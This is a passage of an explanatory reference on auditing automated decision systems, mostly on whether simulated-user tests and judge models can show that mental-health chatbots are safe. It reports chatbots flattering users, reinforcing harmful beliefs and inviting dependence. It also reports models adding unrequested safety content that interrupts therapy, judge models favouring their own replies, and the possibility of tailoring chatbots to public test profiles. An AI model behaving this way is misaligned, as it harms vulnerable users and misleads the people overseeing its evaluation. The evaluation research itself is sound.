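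Much depends on rules that Colorado's attorney general must adopt by 1 January 2027. The August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would require a company that rejected someone because of a score to disclose the score and the personal data behind it. Citing "internal standards" would not be enough. A company that could not explain how the technology influenced a decision would be in breach, which would give employers a legal reason to keep proper records. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* reports that regulators also asked the public to help them choose between two tests involving AI tools.

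A revised draft followed in October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that companies will see the final rules only shortly before they apply, and asks for at least twelve months to comply. The attorney general has offered instead to concentrate enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw complains that this promise isn't binding. The promise is also a problem for rejected applicants, because an honest mistake about one person is neither egregious nor intentional and so would not be an enforcement priority.

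The start date is not quite certain. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay the law. But in late November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still expected the law to take effect on 1 January, the same day as California's rules on automated decisions.

### The schemes against the six capacities

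In the table, "tested" means an organisation following the scheme in full must try out the capacity on the system or its decisions. "Documented only" means a policy, plan, description or record is enough. "Absent" means the scheme requires neither. The ratings are this reference's own judgements. The table omits Colorado's law because it gives people rights rather than setting up a process for examining systems.

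| Scheme | Justification | Safe conduct | Reconstruction | Oversight | Challenge | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certification | Documented only | Documented only | Documented only | Documented only | Documented only | Documented only |
| NIST framework | Tested | Tested | Documented only | Documented only | Documented only | Documented only |
| EU conformity assessment | Tested | Tested | Documented only | Documented only | Absent | Documented only |
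| EU fundamental-rights impact assessment | Absent | Documented only | Absent | Documented only | Documented only | Documented only |
| Canada's questionnaire | Documented only | Documented only | Documented only | Documented only | Documented only | Documented only |
| Assurance case (Turing proposal) | Documented only | Documented only | Documented only | Documented only | Documented only | Documented only |

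Several of these cells are open to dispute. The rating for justification under the EU assessment is generous because it depends on providers stating their purposes honestly. The provider must test the system for its intended purpose, but it also writes the statement of that purpose. If a hiring system's stated purpose is "to predict how interviewers would rate an applicant", the system can pass even if those ratings have little to do with job performance. The health-spending algorithm would also have passed if its stated purpose had been to predict costs.

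A certification body might object to its row of "documented only" entries, because its auditors also interview staff and check that procedures operate. This tests the organisation, and for a capacity such as correction it comes close to what a multi-capacity audit would do. But the auditor checks whether staff handled a complaint according to the procedure, and the standard does not require anyone to find out whether the complaint was right. An employer can set itself a stricter criterion, which the auditor would then check, but it does not have to.

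Oversight is a borderline case under the EU assessment. The Act requires systems to be designed so that people can override and stop them, and a provider can easily show that a stop button works. But the conformity assessment covers only the provider, and whether a recruiter with 126 seconds per application will ever press the button depends on the deployer. Challenge is rated "absent" for the same reason. The EU right to an explanation is a right against the deployer, so the provider's assessment does not cover it.

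A good assurance case would include tests of all six capacities. The Turing proposal is rated "documented only" because a team can complete each step by showing that it took an action, without showing that the action had the intended effect.

### How a wrong score survives a certificate

Suppose the employer that rejected Maria for scoring 0.42 against a cut-off of 0.60 holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that covers recruitment. Its risk register includes unfair scoring, and the control for that risk is a complaints procedure in which trained staff reply within 20 working days.

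When Maria complains, the staff member opens the log, confirms that the approved version of the software gave her a score of 0.42, and replies on the eighth day that the result stands. At the next annual visit, the certification auditor samples 15 of the year's 300 complaint files, so Maria's has a one in twenty chance of being picked. If the auditor picks it, it will pass because it is complete and a trained person replied on time. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 would raise her score to 0.71, but nobody has tested this.

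The certification body has made no mistake here, and the employer has not lied. A conformity assessment would not necessarily help Maria either, because a declared accuracy of 90% already allows for wrong scores like hers.

Colorado's law would help her more. If the final rules keep the August draft's requirements, the employer would have to tell her the score and the main reasons for her rejection. She could have the wrong end date of her last job corrected, and her score would be 0.47 if the employer reran the application, but the employer would not have to correct the score itself. Her best chance would be the human review, since a reviewer who actually read her CV might well invite her to an interview. The employer could reply that reviewing thousands of rejections is not commercially reasonable, and the law gives her no right to sue over that refusal. She could still sue for age discrimination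 under existing law, but she would need evidence, such as the 0.71, that neither the certificate nor the disclosure would provide.

### The defenders' reply

Defenders of certification can fairly say that no scheme guarantees every individual result, just as hospital accreditation does not rule out a wrong diagnosis. They can also blame the auditor in Maria's case rather than the standard. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to review whether its corrective actions worked, and a more demanding auditor could have objected that a procedure that only confirms scores corrects nothing. This reply has merit, but it relies on the auditor to supply a criterion that the standard leaves open, and a competing certifier could offer the employer a less demanding audit.

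Combining the schemes in the table helps less than one might expect, because together they test only justification and safe conduct. Their defenders might add that it is unfair to judge each scheme alone, since a careful employer would hold the certificate, buy software that has passed a conformity assessment and do an impact assessment as well. But an employer could go through every scheme in the table without anyone having tried to reconstruct a decision, planted an error for a reviewer to catch or followed a complaint through to a changed result.

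The defenders of existing schemes have a stronger case against the alternative. Multi-capacity audits have no accredited auditors, agreed thresholds or legal consequences. If every organisation chose its own capacities and thresholds, customers would again have reports they could not compare, and the audits would add another to Dhiman's separate projects. That is a good reason to run the missing tests within existing schemes wherever possible.

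### Using capacity tests inside the schemes

ISO/IEC 42001 lets the organisation choose what to measure, so the employer could adopt two criteria of its own. Reviewers would have to catch at least 80% of planted errors, and changing an irrelevant detail could move no more than 1% of applicants across the cut-off. Once these criteria are part of the employer's management system, the certification auditor can ask what the results were and what the employer did about any failure. A customer could write the same criteria into a contract, which would make two suppliers' certificates easier to compare.

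In the EU, a provider could include the results of stability tests and re-runs in its technical documentation. A city council could test its complaints process with planted errors, then report how many were corrected alongside the description of the process in the complaints section of its fundamental-rights impact assessment. In both cases the audit would supply evidence for the legal assessment without replacing it.

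Colorado's definition of human review may be the best fit for a planted-error test. An employer has to keep records that show its compliance, and the results would reveal whether its reviewers default to the system's output.

A mental-health chatbot can fall outside Colorado's law on automated decisions, which excludes chatbots that answer questions or generate content if nobody intends them for consequential decisions and their terms of use prohibit that use. A separate Chatbot Safety Act takes effect on the same day as that law. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* explains that operators must then have protocols for responding to suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and report annually to the attorney general, who can require figures on how well the safeguards work. An operator could take those figures from its records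 of real conversations or from tests with simulated users.

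## Can simulated conversations show that a mental-health chatbot is safe?

A mental-health chatbot's safety is hardest to test in rare and dangerous situations, such as when a user hints at suicide, believes the neighbours are sending coded messages, or hasn't slept for days and wants help spending their savings. An auditor cannot wait for these users to appear, and it would be wrong to ask people in crisis to test a product that might harm them. Auditors therefore use simulated users, which are language models instructed to play a person with a given profile. Another language model, the judge model, scores the conversations against a rubric. People disagree about whether good results would be sufficient evidence that the chatbot behaves safely, or would show only how one piece of software responds to another.

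### An audit of 810 conversations

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* audits chatbots with a method called SIM-VAIL. Three psychiatrists wrote 30 user profiles by combining five vulnerabilities with six intents. The vulnerabilities are depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and insecure attachment, which involves a fear of abandonment. The simulated user may want the chatbot to confirm a belief, approve a risky action, give reassurance that makes it easier to avoid something, become an emotional support to depend on, play down symptoms, or glorify distress. In one profile, a user with psychosis trusts almost nobody and seeks a secret alliance with the chatbot.

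Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users, with instructions to stay in character and steer the chatbot towards a failure without directly asking for step-by-step help with self-harm, violence or crime. It used each of the 30 profiles in three conversations with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations. Conversations ended after ten turns (a turn is one user message and one reply), or earlier if the simulated user judged that the chatbot had failed. The median length was eight turns.

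Claude Opus 4.5 then scored each conversation from 1 to 10 on 39 dimensions, 13 of which concern mental health. One of these is an overall rating of concerning behaviour, and others cover specific risks, such as reinforcing a harmful belief, supporting a risky action, inviting dependence or responding badly to talk of self-harm. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also scored each turn.

Concerning behaviour was worst with simulated users who had psychosis or mania and mildest with those who had OCD. It was worse when users glorified their state, sought dependence or wanted approval for a risky action than when they wanted reassurance. Of the nine chatbots, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best average score at 1.02, close to the minimum, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02. xAI's Grok 4 had the worst. Newer versions generally did better than older ones from the same company, except at xAI. Newer models have superseded all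 nine, so these scores are weak evidence about the chatbots people use today.

The pattern behind the failures may persist after these models are replaced. Telling an anxious person once that the door is locked is kind, but telling someone with OCD twenty times can strengthen the compulsion to check. The researchers call this a vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop, in which replies that would help most people worsen a particular user's problem. In support of this idea, the chatbots behaved better with simulated users who had the same intents but no mental-health problem, and concerning behaviour generally rose as conversations went on. When the researchers replaced the first seriously concerning reply with a safer one, the chatbot's next five replies scored 0.41 points lower on average, a small but lasting improvement.

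To check the judge model, 27 doctors in the UK and US gave 488 ratings of single exchanges. Their ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.49, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Two doctors who rated the same exchange agreed less, at 0.41. This is weaker validation than the audit's title suggests. Only ten of the doctors gave a specialty, and none of those ten was a psychiatrist. The doctors also checked only the scores for single exchanges. The main results came from scores for whole conversations, which only one psychiatrist checked. That psychiatrist had helped write the profiles, and gave ratings that agreed well with the judge's.

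The UK AI Security Institute funded the simulations through a grant but did not run them. Microsoft AI paid for the doctors' ratings. One of the two lead researchers works for Microsoft, and the other is a paid consultant to it. Microsoft makes a competing chatbot, Copilot, which was not among the nine chatbots.

In *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (2025, since updated with data up to September 2026), Hull, Zhang and colleagues ran the same protocol on Ash, a mental-health chatbot built by the company Slingshot AI. They switched off Ash's separate safety filters and ran each of the 30 profiles three times. Ash scored 1.39, compared with a median of 4.48 for nine general-purpose models. With a judge model from a different family, Ash scored 2.47 and the median was 5.47.

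This is a good result, but all five authors had an interest in it through their ties to Slingshot. Three are current or former employees, a fourth holds advisor shares and the fifth has received a research grant from the company. The SIM-VAIL code is public, but an outsider would need Slingshot's help to test Ash with its filters off. The median is also an easy standard to beat, since Claude Sonnet 4.5, a general-purpose model, averaged 1.02 for concerning behaviour in the original audit.

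### Different definitions of failure

SIM-VAIL covers many kinds of harm and grades each on a scale. VERA-MH, a test from the mental-health company Spring Health, covers only suicide risk and uses more definite criteria. Its rubric has five dimensions: whether the chatbot detects possible risk, confirms it by asking the user, guides the user to human care, holds a supportive conversation, and respects the limits of AI. Each dimension gets one of four ratings: best practice, suboptimal but with low potential for harm, high potential for harm, or not relevant.

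In the current version of *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026), the judge model answers up to 35 questions, most of them yes or no, and starts each dimension with the most serious failures. A "yes" means that the chatbot did something wrong, and it settles the rating for that dimension. A chatbot earns "best practice" only if no question gets a "yes". An auditor can therefore see which failure caused a bad rating without relying on the judge model's own explanation. The test uses 100 user profiles, including 10 with no suicide risk that serve as controls. Belli and colleagues recommend running each profile twice, for up to 30 turns. The output is a grid of 20 figures rather than a pass or fail.

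In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) validated an earlier version with ten profiles and 90 conversations. Three clinicians rated each conversation, and their agreement was 0.77 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. The judge model's agreement with the clinicians' majority view was 0.81. By the judge model's ratings, the chatbots failed to ask properly about suicidal thoughts or immediate safety in half of the conversations.

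A chatbot that delivers a particular therapy can also fail by being too protective. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* sets out five axes for testing whether such a system follows the therapy's procedure, invents clinical facts, stays consistent during a session, responds safely in a crisis, and works equally well for different groups. The paper's own experiments mostly concern adherence to the procedure and safety in a crisis.

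The main experiment uses prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress in which patients describe a memory in detail and stay with the distress until they learn that they can bear it. Four models each replied to 250 moments from simulated sessions. In one, a patient is reliving a car crash, and the reference reply is only a question about how distressed the patient feels. Qwen 3.5 122B instead told the patient they were safe and suggested slow breathing, which interrupts the treatment. Three of the four models used the phrase "you are safe" in between 34% and 42% of their replies. All four nearly always acknowledged the patient's distress, so they would have passed a test of warmth alone.

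The title's claim about safety training goes beyond this evidence, because the researchers compared finished models from different developers and never compared one model before and after safety training. No clinician scored the replies. Only six of the 250 moments involved imminent risk, and the paper gives two different scores for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on those six, 0.72 and 0.33. The interruptions are easier to accept because the paper prints examples that a therapist can check.

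*Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Google DeepMind, trained a model to conduct a patient's first psychiatric interview. The researchers used a Delphi process to choose which relationship skills to test. In this process, experts judge a list over successive rounds until they reach a set level of agreement. Fourteen mental-health experts took part in the first round and eleven in the second. At least 80% endorsed each of the 18 competencies on the final list. Five concern the relationship between person and machine, such as noticing dependence, and five concern crises. Four cover clinical demands such as responding to psychosis, three cover culture and context, and one requires the system to stay within its role.

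The researchers wrote 256 difficult cases by combining the 18 competencies with 21 clinical risks that another panel had chosen. Before training in simulation, the model failed to send urgent cases to urgent care in 30.5% of them. After training, it failed in 12.9%.

The four tests differ in what they count as failure:

| Test | Situation | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| SIM-VAIL | A vulnerable user steers an open conversation towards harm | A matter of degree, such as how far the chatbot reinforces a harmful belief or invites dependence |
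| VERA-MH | A user may be at risk of suicide | A definite act or omission, such as not asking about suicidal thoughts |
| *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* | A patient is doing a therapy exercise | Departing from the therapy, including by adding crisis contacts the exercise does not call for |
| Schmidgall and colleagues | A patient has a first psychiatric interview | Missing a warning sign, recommending an unsafe treatment or underestimating urgency |

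The same behaviour can pass one of these tests and fail another. In a second experiment on therapy exercises, models had to help a client challenge an unhelpful thought. The researchers took 29 ordinary exercises, on subjects such as housework and sleep, and added lines in which the client mentioned thoughts of self-harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often added a check on the client's safety after doing the exercise, and its score for avoiding unnecessary safety content fell from 0.99 to 0.61. Qwen and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite added no such checks, and the researchers call them robust. Under VERA-MH, a chatbot risks the worst rating if it doesn't ask about such thoughts when a user mentions them.

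VERA-MH's approach is better suited to a chatbot that people use alone. A therapist who runs an exposure session knows the patient and can step in, so interrupting the session may do more harm than good. Someone using a chatbot alone usually has no therapist who can step in. An auditor therefore has to record who uses the system and who else is present before choosing a rubric. A provider that can choose the rubric afterwards could pick whichever one its chatbot passes.

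### Experts disagree about the same reply

A panel can agree that a chatbot should respect its limits and still disagree about whether a particular reply does so. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 replies from four language models on eight factors, such as empathy and potential harm. The psychiatrists used the same detailed scale and had trained on it together for 90 minutes. Depending on the factor, between 9% and 30% of the variation in single ratings reflected real differences between the replies. By convention, anything below 40% is poor.

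The lowest figure was for boundaries. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 out of 5 because they wanted each reply to remind the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Both positions are reasonable. The two psychiatrists' mean scores, 2.1 and 3.8, average about 3, which reflects neither view.

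The psychiatrists disagreed more about replies on suicide and self-harm, where a clear answer matters most for an audit, than about replies on most other topics. However, three psychiatrists are too small a sample to show how common each view is. They also saw each reply without the rest of the conversation.

The VERA-MH clinicians agreed far more than the three psychiatrists, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77 compared with 0.15. Better questions probably explain part of the difference, since "Did the chatbot ask about suicidal thoughts?" is easier to answer than "How good were its boundaries?" The six clinicians also all worked for Spring Health and received feedback after each set of 30 conversations. The rubric also prevents some disagreements. Under the rubric, a chatbot should remind users that it is an AI, so a clinician who considers the reminder unnecessary still has to mark the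 chatbot down for omitting it.

High agreement can therefore mean that raters are applying the same rule, without showing that the rule is right. Even with a shared rubric, the three clinicians were not unanimous on about a quarter of ratings. When two clinicians disagreed, most often one gave the best rating and the other gave the worst. Averaging such ratings hides the cases that most need discussion, so an auditor would do better to report them separately and state which clinical view the rubric adopts.

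In SIM-VAIL, the judge model agreed with a doctor slightly more than two doctors agreed with each other, but the doctors agreed so little that this is an easy standard to meet.

### Changing the judge model

Replacing the judge model can change chatbots' scores without changing how they rank. Ash scored 1.39 with one judge and 2.47 with another, but its lead over the nine-model median barely changed, from 3.09 to 3.00. If an auditor had set a maximum score of 2, Ash would have passed with the first judge and failed with the second. The comparison with other chatbots held up when the judge changed, but an absolute pass mark is meaningful only for a named judge.

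The choice of judge model can also change how chatbots rank. In the therapy experiments, three judge models scored the same replies from four models. All three ranked Claude Sonnet 4.6 first, but Claude Opus 4.6 ranked GPT-OSS-20B second and GPT-5.4 ranked it last. Opus's average score for therapeutic appropriateness was 0.52, while GPT-5.4's was 0.90. The researchers found that Opus identified an exposure exercise and penalised interruptions, whereas GPT-5.4 treated the same text as an ordinary supportive conversation and rewarded warmth. The judges agreed no better than chance on whether replies avoided false reassurance.

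A judge can agree closely with clinicians overall and still miss many dangerous replies. In the VERA-MH validation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest agreement with clinicians of any judge, at 0.82, but it missed 23% of the clinicians' ratings of high potential for harm, more than any other judge. GPT-5.2 had slightly lower agreement, at 0.78, but missed only 15% of those ratings. An auditor looking for dangerous conduct should probably prefer GPT-5.2.

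Chatbots used as judges may also favour their own replies. The SIM-VAIL researchers had four chatbots score 357 conversations, including their own. On average, a model scored its own replies 0.9 points lower for concerning behaviour than the other three did. This problem did not affect the main conversation scores, because the judge, Opus 4.5, was not one of the nine chatbots tested. But Sonnet 4.5, which was one of the nine, produced the turn-by-turn scores and played the users in its own test conversations. When GPT-5 replaced it as both judge and user, Sonnet's average score rose from 1.02 to 1.9, which was still the best result.

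Running the same judge again does little to expose these problems, because a judge that gets a situation wrong tends to get it wrong every time. In the VERA-MH validation, each judge agreed with itself almost perfectly over five runs, at 0.92 or more. Bentley and colleagues suggest pooling several judges and not having a model judged by itself or by closely related models. An auditor can also add conversations with known failures and count how many each judge misses, much as seeded errors are used to test human reviewers.

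### Do simulated users resemble patients?

The doctors in the SIM-VAIL study rated individual simulated messages 4.15 out of 5 for realism on average. But clinicians who read whole VERA-MH conversations rated the simulated users' way of communicating only 2.89 out of 5, and some said the users repeated themselves.

Belli and colleagues warn against relying on such ratings at all. Clinicians know how patients talk in therapy, but people write to chatbots differently and often more directly, and nobody has settled what a realistic conversation should look like. The simulated users in early versions of VERA-MH wrote several polished paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely. The developers corrected this, but may have missed subtler faults.

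People often hide suicidal thoughts, so a good test of how a chatbot handles suicide risk needs simulated users who reveal little. The ten original VERA-MH profiles specified low, moderate or high disclosure, but the clinicians' ratings matched the specified level only 36.5% of the time. That is not much better than guessing among three levels, although most mismatches were by one level. A provider could therefore report that its chatbot coped with guarded users when some of those users had been quite open.

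Schmidgall and colleagues come closest to a direct test. Psychiatrists played the patients in one set of interviews and a language model played them in another, using the same 60 scenarios. The same judge model scored both sets. The trained model scored higher when the language model played the patients, and it finished those interviews in a median of 16 turns, compared with 60 with the psychiatrists. Its average advantage over the untrained model was also larger, at 0.34 compared with 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1.

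Simulation got the direction of the improvement right in every clinical category, but it was much worse at showing which scenarios improved most. The correlation between scenarios' improvements in the two settings was only 0.14, which is too low to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size. Training used the same patient simulator, which may explain part of the trained model's inflated advantage. The same problem could affect an audit, because a provider can train its chatbot on simulated users like those in the audit. VERA-MH's profiles are public, and Belli and colleagues acknowledge that developers could tailor a model to them.

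Better simulators may reduce these problems. *SimAI* (2026) builds each simulated patient around a network of thoughts, emotions, behaviours and physical sensations, parts of which become active as the conversation changes. Thirty mental-health professionals and trainees interviewed the patients and rated them more authentic than those from the alternatives tested. But having professionals rate simulated patients, like having psychiatrists play patients, is a substitute for comparing the simulations with people who are actually ill.

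### What ten turns can miss

SIM-VAIL checked whether ending some conversations early had distorted its results. Continuing 766 of them to the full ten turns raised the average score for concerning behaviour by only 0.23 points, so stopping early made little difference within the first ten turns. The check provides no evidence about longer conversations, and the upward trend in the original audit gives some reason to worry about them.

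Ten turns is short compared with real use. Participants in the study of Ash sent an average of 82 messages a week during the first six weeks. Someone can come to depend on a chatbot over months without any single conversation looking alarming. *SimAI* reports safety failures in prolonged interactions with vulnerable simulated users, including risks linked to psychosis. VERA-MH allows 30 turns, but every conversation starts afresh, so it cannot test whether a chatbot remembers a suicide plan that its user described in an earlier conversation.

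These tests also usually examine a model rather than the product people use. SIM-VAIL tested nine models through developers' interfaces, without the memory, filters and special instructions that a product may add. VERA-MH leaves out pop-up warnings and any staff who might step in. The missing parts could make a product safer, if a filter catches a harmful reply, or more dangerous, if memory lets a chatbot build on a user's delusion from week to week. An auditor who wants evidence about the product has to test it with all of its parts in place.

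A transcript also ends before the user acts. The trial by Bean and colleagues showed that a model's skill may not carry over to its users. A chatbot may give the right crisis number to someone who doesn't call, or give a clumsy reply that does no harm because the user ignores it.

### The case for simulation

Defenders of these tests reply that the alternatives are worse for rare and dangerous situations. Real conversations contain few clear examples of some risks, and by the time an auditor finds one, the harm may have happened. Simulation can produce such examples before a new version reaches anyone. SIM-VAIL, for instance, produced 27 conversations involving mania and a risky plan across nine chatbots. Simulation also gives each chatbot the same user profiles, whereas the users of two real products may differ in age, illness and other ways. It is also cheap, and Belli and colleagues put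 the cost of running VERA-MH on one chatbot at about $220.

They can also argue that simulated users need not resemble patients in every respect. If a chatbot encourages a simulated user with mania to stop taking medication, it is capable of that reply, and a real user could receive it. This argument holds for the failures SIM-VAIL found, which were real outputs of the models. But SIM-VAIL's simulated users were set up to provoke problems, so its scores do not show how often ordinary users would encounter one.

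This argument doesn't apply when a chatbot passes. A bridge test is informative because engineers know which loads a bridge will carry, but nobody has a comparable account of what people in distress will write to a chatbot. A clean result shows only that these profiles, played by this model for this many turns, produced no failure that this judge could detect. Simulated conversations can therefore show that a chatbot is unsafe and justify blocking its release, but they cannot by themselves show that it is safe.

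Simulated conversations are still an essential part of an audit, because a provider whose chatbot fails with simulated users has no good reason to try it on real ones. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* similarly compares these tests to laboratory work on a drug, which has to come before trials in people but cannot replace them.

### A study that would settle the question

Evidence is still missing on whether results in simulation predict what happens with real users. To test this, researchers could choose several chatbots with widely different test scores and publish a prediction for each before looking at any real conversations. They would then randomly sample conversations from consenting users, including conversations that the providers' software did not flag. Clinicians from several employers and schools of thought would rate real and simulated conversations with the same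 rubric, without knowing which chatbot had produced them.

Suppose simulation predicts that one chatbot will fail to ask about suicidal thoughts in 5% of the conversations where it should, and another in 20%. Real rates of 6% and 22% would strongly support the method. Real rates of 14% and 15% would mean that the test had exaggerated the difference between the chatbots and made the first look much safer than it was. The researchers would also need to count the kinds of failure that appeared with real users but never in simulation, because a simulation can accurately predict the rate of known failures and still miss others.

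The study would have to follow users for months to show whether these failures hurt people. Comparing users of different chatbots would not be enough, since sicker people may prefer one of them. A provider could instead randomly assign consenting users to one of two versions of its chatbot. Both versions would have met a minimum standard for crisis behaviour, but they would differ in their scores for, say, encouraging dependence. If the scores measure something that matters, users of the better version should become less dependent than users of the other version, and perhaps less ill. Suicide attempts are too rare for most such trials to detect a difference, so evidence on the most serious harm would remain indirect.

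*Beyond Simulations* (2026) checks test-based estimates of risk for one chatbot, Ash, against 20,000 real conversations. No study of this kind has yet compared several chatbots.

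## What evidence from real use adds, and when it expires

A provider can test its chatbot on simulated users before launch, but evidence from real users comes only after people have taken the risk of using it. Auditors therefore have to decide whether a system can pass an audit without that evidence. Two providers have published results from real use, which give some idea of what an audit before launch would miss.

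### 350,000 coaching conversations

Grow Therapy, a US company, connects patients with more than 25,000 clinicians and offers an AI coach for use between therapy sessions. In *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health*, Scult, Havlik and colleagues (2026) describe ten months of the coach's use, covering 352,649 conversations. They argue against having a clinician review every reply, because people watching for rare events struggle to stay attentive for more than half an hour. Grow Therapy's clinicians instead oversee the coach in three layers.

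The first layer comes before release. Clinical psychologists write the coach's instructions, which forbid it to diagnose, recommend medication or handle a crisis itself. Each new version must then do well in simulated conversations. In one of them, a client asks for help with anxiety and only gradually reveals taking extra doses of a prescribed drug. The company gives versions that pass to some real users and compares the results with those of the current version.

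The second layer works during conversations. A separate language model checks each message for signs of suicidal thoughts, self-harm, psychosis, partner violence or a medical emergency. If the concern is moderate, the coach asks about the client's safety and suggests sources of support. If it is serious, the system pauses the conversation, displays a crisis line and alerts the client's therapist, who decides whether to restore access.

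In the third layer, another model scores every conversation afterwards, and clinicians read some of them. The clinicians prioritize safety alerts, read a larger share of the low-scoring and unusually long conversations, and add a random sample of the rest.

These reviews exposed two faults. The safety model was sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis resources they did not need, so the company adjusted its thresholds. The coach was also siding with clients in conflicts with other people, partly because of its memory. The more of the earlier conversation it could draw on, the more it adopted the client's view. After the company cut back the memory, the coach scored better on avoiding flattery. A ten-turn test without memory, such as SIM-VAIL, could easily have missed this fault.

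Scult and colleagues give only one figure for how well the monitoring works. Clinicians confirmed low quality about four times as often in conversations that the scoring model had flagged as in those it had not. The share of poor conversations that the model finds also depends on *f*, the fraction of all conversations it flags:

share found = 4*f* / (4*f* + 1 − *f*)

The model finds about 17% of the poor conversations if it flags 5% of all conversations, and about 57% if it flags 25%. Scult and colleagues do not report what share it flags, how many alerts therapists received, how many of those were false or how many dangerous conversations the safety model missed. The company could estimate the number of missed conversations from its random sample, and an auditor should ask for that estimate.

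The researchers do report that clients' language became more hopeful by the end of 61.9% of conversations. A language model made that judgement, and a coach that flatters its clients might score well on it. Three of the five researchers work for Grow Therapy, one advises it and the fifth collaborates with it on research. All of the coach's users also had a therapist, so even complete figures would be weak evidence about people who use a chatbot alone.

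### The Ash pilot

Slingshot's study of Ash has much better evidence on how users fared. Hull and colleagues used Meta advertisements to recruit US adults with at least moderate depression or anxiety, and followed 299 of them for up to a year, without a control group.

| Time | People assessed | Mean depression score (out of 27) | Mean anxiety score (out of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 299 | 15.5 | 13.1 |
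| 6 weeks | 217 | 10.8 | 9.5 |
| 10 weeks | 159 | 10.2 | 9.4 |
| 6 months | 197 | 9.8 | 8.8 |
| 12 months | 185 | 9.4 | 8.9 |

At ten weeks, depression had improved by an average of 0.93 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.79, which researchers would usually call large improvements. But progress varied widely between users. A statistical model that grouped them by their progress classed 57.2% as non-responders, 37.1% as improving and 5.7% as improving rapidly.

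It is hard to know how much of the improvement Ash caused. People tend to join such studies when they feel particularly bad, and many would have felt better a few weeks later anyway. About a quarter of the participants were also in therapy, and 37% were taking psychiatric medication. Hull and colleagues acknowledge the problem but point out that depression scores in the Ash study fell by 34% in ten weeks, while symptoms in the control groups of therapy trials improve by only about 16%. This suggests that Ash helped, but the people in those trials may have differed from Ash's users in many ways.

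Drop-out adds to the uncertainty. Nearly half of the participants missed the ten-week assessment. The study also included only people who completed at least one follow-up, so the 299 participants do not include anyone who gave up before then. Only 106 participants used Ash in the second half of the year, so at least 79 of the 185 people assessed at twelve months had not used it for about six months. Any lasting improvement in those people is harder to attribute to Ash.

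Hull and colleagues associate heavier use with better outcomes, but this holds only for the two groups that improved. Among non-responders, each additional standard deviation of use in a two-week period was associated with a change in depression score that was 0.82 points worse. This may be because people write more when they feel worse, but an auditor concerned about dependence would still want to see the result, which the study's summary leaves out.

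Ash's safety software flagged 76 of 7,493 sessions as possible crises, and clinicians agreed with every flag. A check of 1,200 randomly chosen sessions found no missed crises, which is good evidence but does not rule them out. If 16 of the unflagged sessions had contained a crisis, the software would have caught only 83% of crises, and a sample of that size would still have had about a 6% chance of including none of the 16. The study also excluded people with psychosis, severe addiction or active suicidal thoughts, who would have tested the software hardest.

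### What trials have tested

A randomised trial with a control group can separate a chatbot's effect from ordinary recovery. *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a trial by Heinz and colleagues in which users of Therabot, a generative chatbot, improved more than people on a waiting list. *Development, system design, safety, and performance metrics of a conversational agent* puts the trial's effects at between 0.63 and 0.90 standard deviations.

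A waiting list is an easy comparison for a treatment to beat. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*, the psychologist Robert Levenson observes that trials using one almost always find something to be better than nothing. Nicholas Jacobson, who worked on the Therabot trial, defends waiting lists for early research but says that chatbots should ultimately be compared with established treatments delivered by people.

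A 2025 review in *World Psychiatry* by Hua, Siddals, Ma and others covered 160 studies of mental-health chatbots published from 2020 to 2024. It sorted them into laboratory tests, pilots that examined whether people would use the chatbot, and tests of whether symptoms improved. Only 16% of the studies of chatbots built on large language models tested whether symptoms improved, compared with 47% across all types of chatbot, including older ones that follow scripts. Reviews often cite the 16% as the share of studies that have tested clinical efficacy. *Barriers and Facilitators to the Use of Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents* is one example.

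The figure therefore counts studies, not products, and includes them whether or not the chatbot worked. It stops at 2024, so it is out of date. Later reviews suggest that the basic problem remains. Of the 27 studies in *Barriers and Facilitators*, three were randomised trials and 18 had no control group.

The existing results vary widely. *Mapping Technologies, Support Functions, Evaluation Outcomes, and Safety Governance* summarises a 2025 meta-analysis of generative chatbots, which found a modest average benefit with wide prediction intervals. A prediction interval estimates the range in which a new chatbot's effect is likely to fall, so when it is wide, the average is a poor guide to any particular product. An auditor should therefore not accept the Therabot trial as evidence that a different chatbot works.

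### Harms that build up over time

Even a good trial measures only average symptoms over a fixed period. In *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, Cha (2026) argues that many harms from personalised systems emerge only with continued use. These systems behave differently with each user, so a test on a fresh account examines behaviour that few regular users will see.

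Cha thinks current audits rest on three mistaken assumptions: that auditors can specify harms outside real use, that members of a demographic group experience the same harms, and that harms stay the same over time. For example, someone may at first enjoy a chatbot's suggestions of food from their own culture but later see them as stereotyping.

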